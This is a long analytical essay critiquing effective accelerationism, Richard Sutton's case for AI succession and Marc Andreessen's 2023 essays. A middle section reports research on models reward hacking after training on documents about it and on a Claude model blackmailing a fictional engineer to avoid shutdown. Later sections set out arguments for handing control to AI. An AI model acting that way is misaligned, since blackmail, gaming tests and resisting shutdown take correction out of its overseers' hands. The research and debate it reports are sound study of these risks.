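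Hsu, who is on Verdon's side, nevertheless suggested to him that safety advocates would accept as much variety as possible if the risk of a disaster for humanity stayed very low. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because the rare and unpredictable events that people would suppress are also the source of major inventions. He has a point when nobody can tell good surprises from bad ones beforehand, but people often can, at least in part. Drug companies, for example, try many unusual compounds, but they start with cells and small groups of volunteers so that a poisonous one harms few people.

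Verdon adds that stagnation is dangerous too, since it might one day leave a civilisation with no defence against an asteroid. This is true over millions of years, but the last asteroid known to have caused a mass extinction struck 66 million years ago, so a few more years of testing AI would hardly change the risk.

### From "the universe favours" to "we should"

Even if the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help the process along. The philosopher David Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how they got there. A reader made the same objection beneath the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, because he says the will of the universe is for her to die and return her nutrients to the soil.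 The doctor's explanation of the nitrogen cycle may be correct, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to let her die.

Verdon's main answer is that resisting progress is futile. "You don't actually have the power to stop progress," he told Hsu, so people can only choose whether to cause unnecessary suffering along the way. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) criticises the movement for subordinating human dignity to a technological imperative "framed as inevitable". The claim also conflicts with much else that Verdon believes. Later in the same interview he said that "the world is way more steerable than you think". He also credits his movement with helping to prevent heavy regulation of AI, but if safety advocates could have stopped progress without him, it wasn't inevitable.

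The movement's slogan "accelerate or die" turns the argument into advice that people, companies and countries should keep up if they want to survive, because those that fall behind will lose out to those that don't. This version avoids Hume's objection because it assumes the listener already wants to survive. But it needs evidence that slower competitors do lose out, and fast growth doesn't always help survival. A tumour, for example, can outgrow the tissue around it and then die with the patient.

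The advice is also less comforting than it sounds. In Verdon's view, humans who stay as they are will gradually die out, while those who change quickly will stop resembling what they were. He expects some people to merge with machines and some machines to have no human element at all, and says he is at peace with all of these paths. Someone who hopes their grandchildren will live recognisably human lives may reasonably wonder what they would gain by accelerating. The *Notes* address the worry that the machines might have no inner life. Verdon and bayeslord write that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones in evolution. They give no evidence for this, and unconscious chess programs have been beating human players for decades.

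Verdon also answers with a claim about what is valuable. He thinks pleasure and pain are only rough signals of whether an organism will persist, and that it would be better to aim for persistence directly, since physicists can measure it. He compares critics who find this view not human enough to the people who shouted at Galileo. He also argues that trying to maximise pleasure leads to slot machines and drugs. That is a fair warning to anyone who values only pleasure, but few safety advocates need to hold that view to oppose human extinction.

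The deeper answer explains why pain evolved, but that doesn't cover every reason to care about it. A dying patient's pain no longer protects anything, but a doctor still has good reason to relieve it. Being measurable also doesn't make a thing valuable. Physicists can measure mass very precisely, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to maximise it.

### What central planners cannot know

The best argument in the *Notes* does not depend on thermodynamics and is close to Hayek's case for prices. Verdon and bayeslord point out that governments have to act on simple models of what a rule will do. The information governments get is incomplete and loses detail as it travels up through layers of officials, and the economy has changed by the time they respond. A mistake at the top, or a corrupt official there, affects everyone at once.

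Suppose a health ministry had to approve every use of AI in clinics. A nurse in one clinic might know that a program keeps misreading a particular doctor's notes, while a receptionist in another might know that it saves her an hour a day. Little of this would reach the ministry, and what did would be months old. If clinics could choose for themselves, the first might drop the program and the second might keep it, without anyone at the ministry having to understand why.

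Verdon has become more moderate about government since 2022. In the 2026 interview he said he used to want no centralisation but now thinks some balance is necessary. He argues that the top should exert only a little control because little information can reach it. His model is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which sets one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. He could imagine some regulation of AI along these lines, but he thinks no current proposal has the right scope and prefers no regulation for now.

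The argument works well against detailed central instructions. It is much weaker against broad rules, such as a duty to publish safety tests or to pay for any damage, because these let developers use what they know. Prices also reflect only the costs that somebody has to pay. A laboratory that takes a small risk of starting an epidemic would bear hardly any of the cost if one broke out, so its accounts would look healthy until then. If variety in policy is as useful as variety in technology, as Verdon maintains, that is some reason to let each of the fifty American states try its own AI laws.

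He does apply the argument to private companies. He most fears that one company or country will gain far more capable AI than the rest and use it to dominate them. He therefore supports open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, and wants a constitutional right to computing power modelled on the right to bear arms. He thinks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a good person who is building something that less honest people will try to seize.

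Verdon and Hsu also think safety advocates are on a path to tyranny, even if most mean well. They argue that controlling AI would require a world government, because any country that kept building it would overtake those that stopped. Whoever ran that government would control the most powerful AI, and the job would attract people who love power. These are serious objections to a permanent worldwide ban, but they hardly apply to a law that requires yearly audits. Countries have also restricted technology by treaty without a world government, as they did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But those chemicals had substitutes, and governments would find advanced AI much harder to give up.

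### Do warnings make AI misbehave?

Verdon accuses safety advocates of bringing about what they fear. He says that people "hyperstition" (Land's word) the outcomes they think about, much as a car drifts towards whatever the driver is looking at. In his examples, researchers who study dangerous viruses may let one escape, and writers who vividly described human-level AI convinced company founders that it would be worth building. He adds that if machines ever come to care about their own survival, talk of bombing data centres will give them a reason to fight. He jokes that he first asks worried people whether they have an anxiety disorder, and he advises them to stop thinking about the danger.

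The claim about company founders has some support, since Altman has credited Yudkowsky with helping prompt the decision to start OpenAI. But the promise of enormous power is what attracted investors, and accelerationists advertise it at least as eagerly as safety advocates do.

Researchers have tested a narrower possibility, that the warnings affect AI models directly. A language model learns by predicting huge amounts of text, including novels and essays in which AI deceives or kills people. When it later plays the part of an AI assistant, it might imitate the AIs in those texts. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported preliminary evidence for this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They trained Anthropic's model Claude on documents that discussed its supposed tendency to cheat on tests but contained no examples of cheating. The model then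 cheated more or less often, depending on the documents.

The AI Futures Project, which had published a widely read scenario about AI escaping human control, replied to such worries later that year in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*. The group notes that ordinary further training removed most of the cheating in that experiment. It also argues that one more story would be a tiny share of the training text, and that AI companies could leave such stories out. It adds that if machines turned out well or badly because of what people had written about them, the engineers would already have failed at their job.

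Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test from the start of training. They built four small language models that differed only in what they learned about AI. Each model answered thousands of questions that offered a good and a bad course of action, such as accepting shutdown or secretly avoiding it. They wrote extra training documents to match some of the questions and held back others, drawn from a textbook, to test whether any effect would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

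| Training text | Questions matching the extra documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45 to 31 per cent suggests that existing writing about AI does some harm. It doesn't show how much of the harm comes from safety advocates, because the filter also caught science fiction and general discussion of AI. The extra documents about misbehaving AI made the model's answers slightly worse on matching questions and no worse on the textbook ones. After the kind of further training that companies give their products, the model trained on those documents even behaved better than the one trained on ordinary web text.

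The most helpful documents often describe an AI that considers doing something bad and decides against it. Writing them requires thinking about the danger. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were far behind the best available and that multiple-choice questions are a crude test.

A larger test was less encouraging about using good stories to improve AI. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes trying to repeat the effect on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's commercial models. OpenAI trained each version on 230,000 of the same documents. The differences between the versions mostly faded once the model had learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems. In more realistic tests, such as impossible programming tasks that can lead a model to cheat, the versions trained on good and bad stories behaved about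 equally well.

Anthropic found a stronger effect in its own models. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down in up to 96 per cent of trials. *Teaching Claude why*, which Anthropic published in May 2026, attributes this largely to what the model had learned from its original training text, which later safety training had failed to correct. That safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas in the experiment the model was acting on its own with software tools. When Anthropic trained a model on documents about how Claude should behave and on stories about admirable AI, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

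The press focused on the stories. Leistner (2026) reported in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* that Anthropic had traced the behaviour to online fiction. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* quotes Anthropic's phrase "internet text that portrays AI as evil". Much of that text is entertainment and has little to do with the safety movement. Verdon himself lists *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer murders astronauts, among his favourite films.

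Verdon is thus partly right that stories about dangerous AI can influence AI, at least when developers do little to counteract them, but his remedy doesn't follow from this. Anthropic learned about the blackmail because its researchers were looking for it, and nearly all its models since late 2025 have passed that particular test.

### From Twitter joke to political mood

In 2023 well-known technology figures began adding "e/acc" to their online names, including Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator. Many supporters did not work on AI. The New Atlantis explains their interest as a reaction to years of public criticism of the technology industry, and cites an informal poll in which adherents split about evenly between left and right. The founders were sometimes milder than their slogans. Bayeslord said that work on making AI reliable was valuable, but wanted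 "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

The movement became famous in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and reinstated him within days. Many people saw this as a fight between caution and speed. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dates e/acc's entry into the mainstream to this episode and describes both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin philosophical cover for Silicon Valley's usual impulses. Shortly afterwards, Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Verdon. He appeared under his own name the next day and continued to promote the movement and Extropic, which had raised $14.1 million.

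Verdon has since said that the character was partly a tactic. Social media rewarded extreme opinions, he explained on Hsu's podcast, so he took the position furthest from the prevailing one to pull the debate, and eventually policy, towards the middle. He could also post a hundred short messages a day, while hardly anyone read a long, careful one. This makes it hard to tell which of the movement's early statements he meant literally.

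By 2026 few people used the e/acc label, and there was disagreement about why. Some declared the movement dead. AI had become an everyday tool that many people associated with lost jobs and mediocre products, so enthusiasm for it no longer seemed rebellious. Others thought e/acc had faded because it had got what it wanted, a government that mostly left the industry alone. Verdon was still defending his philosophy that year, including in a debate with Vitalik Buterin, and he preferred the second explanation. "We won, right? At least for now," he said, though he thought this might be starting to change.

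It is hard to know how much he contributed to that victory. Investors and free-market conservatives had reasons to oppose AI regulation that did not depend on e/acc, and few of them seem to have needed its thermodynamic argument. The movement did give them a name, some jokes and a confident tone.

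## Richard Sutton and the argument for AI succession

Verdon uses thermodynamics to argue for accepting that machines may replace people. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, reaches a similar conclusion by asking who will hold power once some minds are smarter than ours. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which earn the most reward, and he shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has since co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build AI that learns from its own experience rather than from people.

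In 2023 Sutton recorded a short talk called "AI Succession" for a conference in Shanghai. He argued that people should prepare for power to pass from humanity to AI and should not fear it. Two years later, he set out the argument step by step in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

### Four premises

Sutton's argument has four premises, which he considers "clear and sure to happen":

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people do not agree on how anyone should run it.
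2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass either to AI or to humans who have augmented themselves with it. The first premise matters because a world government might be able to forbid superintelligence, whereas rival countries and companies have reasons to keep pursuing it.

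Patel accepted all four premises. But "inevitable" is a strong word for a conclusion that depends on four forecasts. Someone who thought each was 90 per cent likely, and independent of the others, should put the chance of all four at about 66 per cent.

The fourth premise is the weakest. The cleverest humans rarely rule the others, even though humans dominate chimpanzees, because power also depends on property, law, armies and trust. A brilliant machine that owned nothing and ran on somebody else's computers would first need people to yield power to it. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains better than Sutton does why they might. Competition would push organisations to replace people with AI, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less need to please its citizens. The paper forecasts an outcome close to Sutton's but calls it an existential catastrophe.

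Sutton's conclusion also covers two very different futures. If people augment themselves gradually, the beings in charge may be descendants of people alive today, with improvements such as better memory. If separate machines take over, they may have no tie to anyone now alive. Most people would care a great deal about the difference, but the four premises do not show which future is more likely.

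### Why Sutton welcomes succession

A person could accept Sutton's whole forecast and still be horrified by it. He recognises this in the interview, where he says that succession could turn out well or badly. He is less careful in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, where he calls AI the inevitable next step in the development of the universe and says that people should therefore embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". That doesn't follow, because people can have good reason not to embrace something inevitable. Everyone will die, but few people embrace death, and people still try to influence when and how it happens.

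Sutton has other reasons for supporting AI succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he thinks building one would be a great success in that effort. He also asks his listeners to take the point of view of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to things that it designs. Parents can make an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works, but Sutton expects the makers of designed minds to understand them and therefore be able to improve them.

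Today's AI doesn't fit this description. Engineers design the procedure that trains a language model, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of small adjustments that no one chose individually, and researchers often cannot explain why it gives a particular answer. Sutton would probably reply that he has a different kind of AI in mind. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that he expects people to look back on language models as a "momentary fixation". In that case, his reason for pride applies to machines that nobody has built yet.

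Sutton also sees little worth defending in the present state of the world. "I think it's pretty bad," he told Patel, and he warned people against feeling entitled to the future because they were here first. Patel answered that even a Russian who was sick of the tsar would have been wise to ask what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted. Sutton suggested that people could choose to regard AIs as part of humanity, but Patel objected that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of them. A successor might be cruel, or it might feel nothing, leaving a universe full of intelligence with nobody to enjoy it. Sutton's four stages of the universe do not depend on whether successors are kind or can feel anything.

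### Are AIs like children?

The roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name, and Sutton often makes the same comparison. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which reposts part of an October 2025 article, quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, Sutton began his answer by saying that he saw nothing "sacred about human DNA".

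Patel used the comparison against Sutton, arguing that sensible parents try to raise a son who would behave decently if he became president, even though they don't plan for him to become one. He thought AI developers could likewise aim for honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel said there probably weren't, but that this had never stopped people from educating their children. Sutton did not really dispute this, and added that children will always come up with values that seem strange to their grandparents.

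By this point Sutton had conceded a good deal to safety researchers, since much of their work aims to give AI decent values before it becomes powerful. The comparison between AI and children has other limits. A child starts out weak, spends about eighteen years growing up among similar beings and cannot make a million copies of itself overnight. Parents can accept that their children will live differently without agreeing to be killed by them. Society also has rough equivalents of an off button for adults, since police can arrest them and courts can lock them up.

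The comparison works better as an argument for treating AI well. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Rifat describes a 2023 discussion at a University of Toronto conference where Sutton said it would be unethical to keep powerful AI systems as slaves. He thought some of them, though not self-driving cars, might be more like citizens than tools. If AIs turn out to have feelings, this is a serious point. But citizens live under the same laws as everyone else, so treating AIs as citizens is very different from letting them succeed humanity.

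### Cooperation and consent

Sutton hopes that people and machines will live together through "decentralised cooperation", in which each pursues its own goals and both gain. He contrasts this with centralised control. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he described letters to pause AI, limits on computing power and efforts to align AI with people's goals as centralised control, and compared them to tariffs and controls on speech. He thinks fear drives all of them. He has also called doomers "out of line" and said he was disappointed in fellow researchers whose warnings might turn the public against their field.

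This charge, like Verdon's similar charge of tyranny, has some force against a permanent worldwide ban. But a company that trains its own model to be honest is not controlling anyone else. Pointing out that people are afraid doesn't settle much either, since they may have good reason to be.

Sutton's hope for cooperation also conflicts with his fourth premise. People usually cooperate because each has something the other needs and neither can take it by force. If the most intelligent beings always end up with the power, that balance won't last. At the Toronto discussion, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. Both overlooked the moa, a giant flightless bird that people hunted to extinction within a couple of centuries of settling New Zealand, for food rather than out of hostility.

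Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and called this "a very important point", but it is hard to see how change could be voluntary if it will happen whatever anyone wants. Lovely (2026) writes of the race to build AGI, in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, that "No one voted for this, nor would they if given the chance." Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent. Sutton answers that most people have never had much influence over atom bombs or governments either. He is right about the bombs, but voters do remove governments, and having little influence is a poor reason to give it up.

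### Hendrycks and colleagues on the danger of welcoming succession

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside discuss Sutton in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), in a chapter on malicious use that also covers bioterrorism. They fear that someone who thinks succession would be good might deliberately release a powerful AI without safeguards, and that one such person could be enough. They quote Sutton as saying that AIs "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". They also cite Google co-founder Larry Page, who reportedly called it "speciesist" to insist on human control of AI.

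The quotations are damaging, but it is harsh to include Sutton in the chapter. He has not proposed releasing a dangerous system, and in Toronto that same year he talked mostly about peaceful coexistence. Hendrycks and colleagues show that eminent people hold this view, which many readers would otherwise find hard to believe, but they don't show that anyone is preparing to act on it. Their point about safeguards is stronger, because it requires only one reckless admirer, whatever Sutton himself intends.

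### Do accelerationists and safety advocates want the same future?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a broader accusation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these overlapping movements look forward to enhanced or digital beings who spread through space. Gebru and Torres trace the movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that their followers started the race to build AGI. On this account, accelerationists and many safety advocates share a post-human goal and disagree only about how to reach it. Accelerationists want to pursue it without delay, while safety advocates fear that careless development would kill everyone first. Gebru and Torres would prefer engineers to build AI for specific tasks, which they can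 test properly.

There is some evidence for a shared goal. Yudkowsky at first wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible, and later wanted to stop it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI. But the estimate is an informed impression rather than a survey result, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks at the time.

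Even when people share a goal, how they would reach it can matter more than Gebru and Torres allow. Suppose one person hopes that people will choose to change their bodies and minds over several centuries, and another would let machines replace everybody in the 2030s. Both expect a post-human future, but under the first plan everyone alive today gets to live out their life and have a say in what comes next.

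Many safety advocates have no post-human goal. A parent can worry about chatbots, a scientist can fear engineered pandemics, and a legislator can want yearly audits without having one. A link to eugenics also does not settle whether advanced AI is likely to escape human control.

### The dispute of November 2026

Among people who expect AI to take over, Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, distinguishes a minority who would welcome human extinction from a larger group who favour "handover", in which people survive in comfort but a benevolent AI decides where civilisation goes. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that handover was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying. Handover is a gentle form of succession, since AI would become the most powerful party even if it treated people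 well.

The argument reached the news on 25 November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills relied on unnamed sources and on past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. In February, Amodei had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay, he had imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

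Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software by itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that he did not address his earlier remarks.

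Most of those remarks are compatible with his denial, because a machine can do a task such as driving a car without governing anyone. The economy in the essay is harder to reconcile with it, although he presented that economy as only one possibility. An AI that is given tasks can also gradually come to govern. Suppose a city lets an AI time its traffic lights, then plan its bus routes, then draft its budget. If the drafts are good and the councillors come to approve them unread after a few years, the AI is in effect governing the city, though no one there voted for that.

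Commentators disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. Williams does not, and thinks it reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public, but complains that no AI company has a workable alternative to handover. Mowshowitz knows of only one alternative that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence. Commercial motives make all the public statements harder to interpret. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, notes that Anthropic had gone public the week before, and that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

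People's views on AI succession poorly predict how fast they want AI to develop. Sam Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, reject a handover while their companies race to build more powerful systems. Amodei also rejects it, but would slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs or to keep AI from building its own successors with too little supervision. Elon Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors", yet *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) lists him among the executives who called for more caution earlier in the year. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many safety advocates read, would let an AI choose humanity's direction if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Sutton himself is in no great hurry, and said in 2025 that superintelligent agents would take several decades.

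### Why a deregulationist needs no view on succession

Suppose a legislature wants to license every AI program that reads X-rays. A supporter of deregulation might object that licences would cost hospitals money and keep good programs from patients, and that courts already deal with negligence. These objections don't depend on any view about whether humans or AI will eventually rule the Earth.

She could also firmly oppose succession. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI before joining OpenAI, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", a common argument against regulating early. Yet in a Harvard lecture in October 2026 he attacked what he calls the "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people as the main force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”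 That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. He also considers it premature, arguing that someone who held it five or ten years ago and learned what today's AI can do would have expected far more unemployment than there is.

Ball admitted that he could be wrong. He said that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete human-run ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to go. The usual case for free markets is that people gain when they trade. If most of the buyers, sellers and owners were machines, the economy could grow enormously without making any person better off. A deregulationist would then have to decide whether an AI may own a company, and calculating compliance costs would not answer that question.

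## Marc Andreessen's essays of 2023

Marc Andreessen helped write Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular in 1993, and later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in young companies. In 2023 he published two essays that brought the accelerationist case to far more readers than Verdon's thermodynamics had reached. *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) appeared in June, just after warnings about human extinction had made the front pages. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, quotes him as saying he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington". *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) followed in October.

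The June essay deals with five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. The manifesto is more like a creed. It repeats "We believe" more than a hundred times and ends with a list of "patron saints" in place of references.

### Growth, markets and intelligence

In the manifesto, Andreessen says economic growth comes from more people, more natural resources and better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources have limits, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever. He believes "everything good is downstream of growth", because a richer society can pay for research, welfare and defence.

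Andreessen leaves it to markets to determine which technologies are worth building. Like Land and Verdon, he relies on Hayek's point that prices reflect knowledge no planner has. He calls the market a "discovery machine" in which sellers find out what people need by offering them something, and have to learn or close if nobody buys it. He also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, while the rest goes to society.

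Much of this is ordinary economics, and few economists would deny that technology is the main cause of long-run growth. But Nordhaus's estimate covers how innovators and their customers share the gains, not the damage to bystanders. Leaded petrol gave drivers smoother engines and its makers a profit, but it also harmed the brains of children who breathed the fumes.

Andreessen opens the June essay by arguing that smarter people tend to do better at school and work, live longer and make better decisions, and that human intelligence produced everything from medicine to music. He expects AI to add to that intelligence by giving every child an "infinitely patient" tutor, every scientist a tireless assistant and every general an adviser who prevents needless deaths. He credits human intelligence with raising living standards 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. Estimates of income per person suggest a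 rise closer to a hundredfold in the richest countries, though they cannot fully capture the value of antibiotics or the telephone.

Some of the benefits of intelligence come from having more of it than other people. If ten candidates for one job all get the same brilliant coach, nine will still be turned down. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, argues similarly that countries at war often want to kill a lot of people, and that better advice would help them do it. These objections do not apply to the best part of Andreessen's case, the scientist's AI assistant, since a new cure can help everyone at once.

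The manifesto also claims that a free market guarantees high employment however good machines become. Andreessen infers this from comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything, which the economist David Ricardo described in 1817. But the principle doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. Suppose a lawyer drafts one contract an hour, and an AI program that costs $3 an hour to run drafts 60. A contract then costs five cents. The lawyer can still find customers, but she will earn five cents an hour, unless computing is so scarce that its owners would rather save it for other work.

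### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen writes nearly as much about the people who worry about AI as about their worries. He relies mainly on a model from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, while the bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, welcomed the closing of legal shops.

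In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if rules kept out start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the "too big to fail" banks, and he points out that the same banks are now much larger.

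The model counts against an AI rule only if the rule burdens newcomers more than established firms and the lost competition matters more than the harm the rule prevents. Some proposals clearly meet the first condition. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, notes that Altman had suggested licensing AI developers. A licence that takes a year and a team of lawyers to obtain would inconvenience OpenAI and could put a start-up out of business. But a duty to publish safety tests that applied only to companies spending over $100 million on a single AI model would exempt nearly all start-ups.

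The banking example is weaker than it looks. The Dodd-Frank Act was also meant to make banks safer, and after the crisis regulators required large banks to hold more capital against losses. The banks' growth does not show whether they have become less likely to collapse.

The model also fits supporters of deregulation. Scholars who sincerely believe in open competition are the Baptists, and investors whose companies would save money without rules are the bootleggers. Having both kinds of supporter doesn't make deregulation a bad idea. Andreessen accepts that the Baptists who favor AI regulation may be right and that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives", but he still does so when he writes that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. Jacobs followed a link behind this accusation and found Stanford researchers who had studied AI's benefits as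 well as its dangers. The accusation also fits Hinton badly, because he left a job at Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks.

### The charge that AI safety is a cult

Andreessen offers a different explanation for people who warn about AI while building it. He recalls the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the effort to build the atomic bomb and later agonised over it: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." A chief executive who says a product could end the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful, so vanity may well explain some of the warnings. But someone can confess out of vanity and still be telling the truth, and Oppenheimer's bomb did kill a great many people.

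Andreessen also counts the movement against AI risk among the cults for which he says California is "justifiably famous". He mentions the Peoples Temple, more than 900 of whose members died in Guyana in 1978, and Heaven's Gate, whose followers killed themselves in 1997. He cites talk of airstrikes on data centres as a sign that the movement may turn violent.

The accusation that the AI safety movement is a cult would matter if people feared AI because their friends did and kept fearing it whatever the evidence. There is some truth in this, since part of the movement in the San Francisco Bay Area is close-knit, and people who live and work with others who expect the world to change completely within a few years can easily lose their sense of proportion. But Hinton and Bengio spent their careers in mainstream computer science. Cults also rarely tolerate open disagreement, and the movement quarrels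 in public about nearly everything, including whether Anthropic is its best hope or a traitor.

The idea of airstrikes comes from Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *Time*, which argued that governments should enforce an international ban even if that meant destroying a data centre that broke it. The proposal is alarming, though it concerns force by states rather than by followers of a sect. Few safety advocates endorse it. Jacobs complains that Andreessen treats Yudkowsky, one of the most extreme critics of AI, as typical.

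Accusations of this kind are also easy to return, and they don't help anyone decide whether advanced AI is dangerous. Maréchal makes the same accusation against believers in superhuman AI, and an unfriendly reader of the manifesto could point to its creed, its saints and its offer to help unbelievers out of their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain".

### Can a machine want anything?

In the essay's main statement on extinction, Andreessen's only direct argument is that the fear of it is a category error. He compares AI to a toaster and writes that it has no wants or goals and "doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive". He argues that animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control.

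Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply on the blog of another venture capital firm, finds many questionable assumptions in that one sentence. The argument works only if wanting requires life and harm requires wanting. A chess program is not alive and presumably feels no desire to win, but it still finds ways to trap its opponent's king. Safety advocates worry about systems that pursue goals with similar skill in the real world, whether or not those systems feel anything.

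The point about evolution is better. Nobody has bred AI to fear death or seek status, and it is a mistake to assume that intelligent machines will share the drives of apes. Safety advocates reply that a machine does not need an inherited fear of death to resist being shut down, because almost any long task goes better if nobody switches off the machine doing it. In the manifesto, Andreessen praises markets for making natural selection work on ideas and machines, which unintentionally suggests another reply. If companies keep copying the AI systems that hold on to customers and resources best, something like a survival instinct could develop.

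Andreessen is also inconsistent about what AI is. Jacobs notes that he describes AI as infinitely compassionate a few pages before he calls it mere code. In the manifesto, he writes that engineers are "literally making sand think".

### Can anyone test the danger?

Andreessen asks safety advocates what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how people will know when they are getting into a danger zone. He thinks their usual answer is that he can't prove a disaster won't happen, and he calls that unscientific.

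These were good questions in 2023, when much of the case for danger consisted of thought experiments. Nobody can test in advance whether AI will cause human extinction, but people can test parts of the argument, such as whether a system will deceive its users or resist being shut down. Anthropic's blackmail experiment was a test of this kind, and the model failed it. Safety frameworks try to answer the question about the danger zone. Someone who thinks it is unanswered has a reason to support mandatory testing.

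The lack of a decisive experiment is also no reason to ignore a danger. No one has tested whether a full nuclear war would destroy civilisation, but governments still try to avoid one. Andreessen's own forecast of unlimited growth would fail his three questions too.

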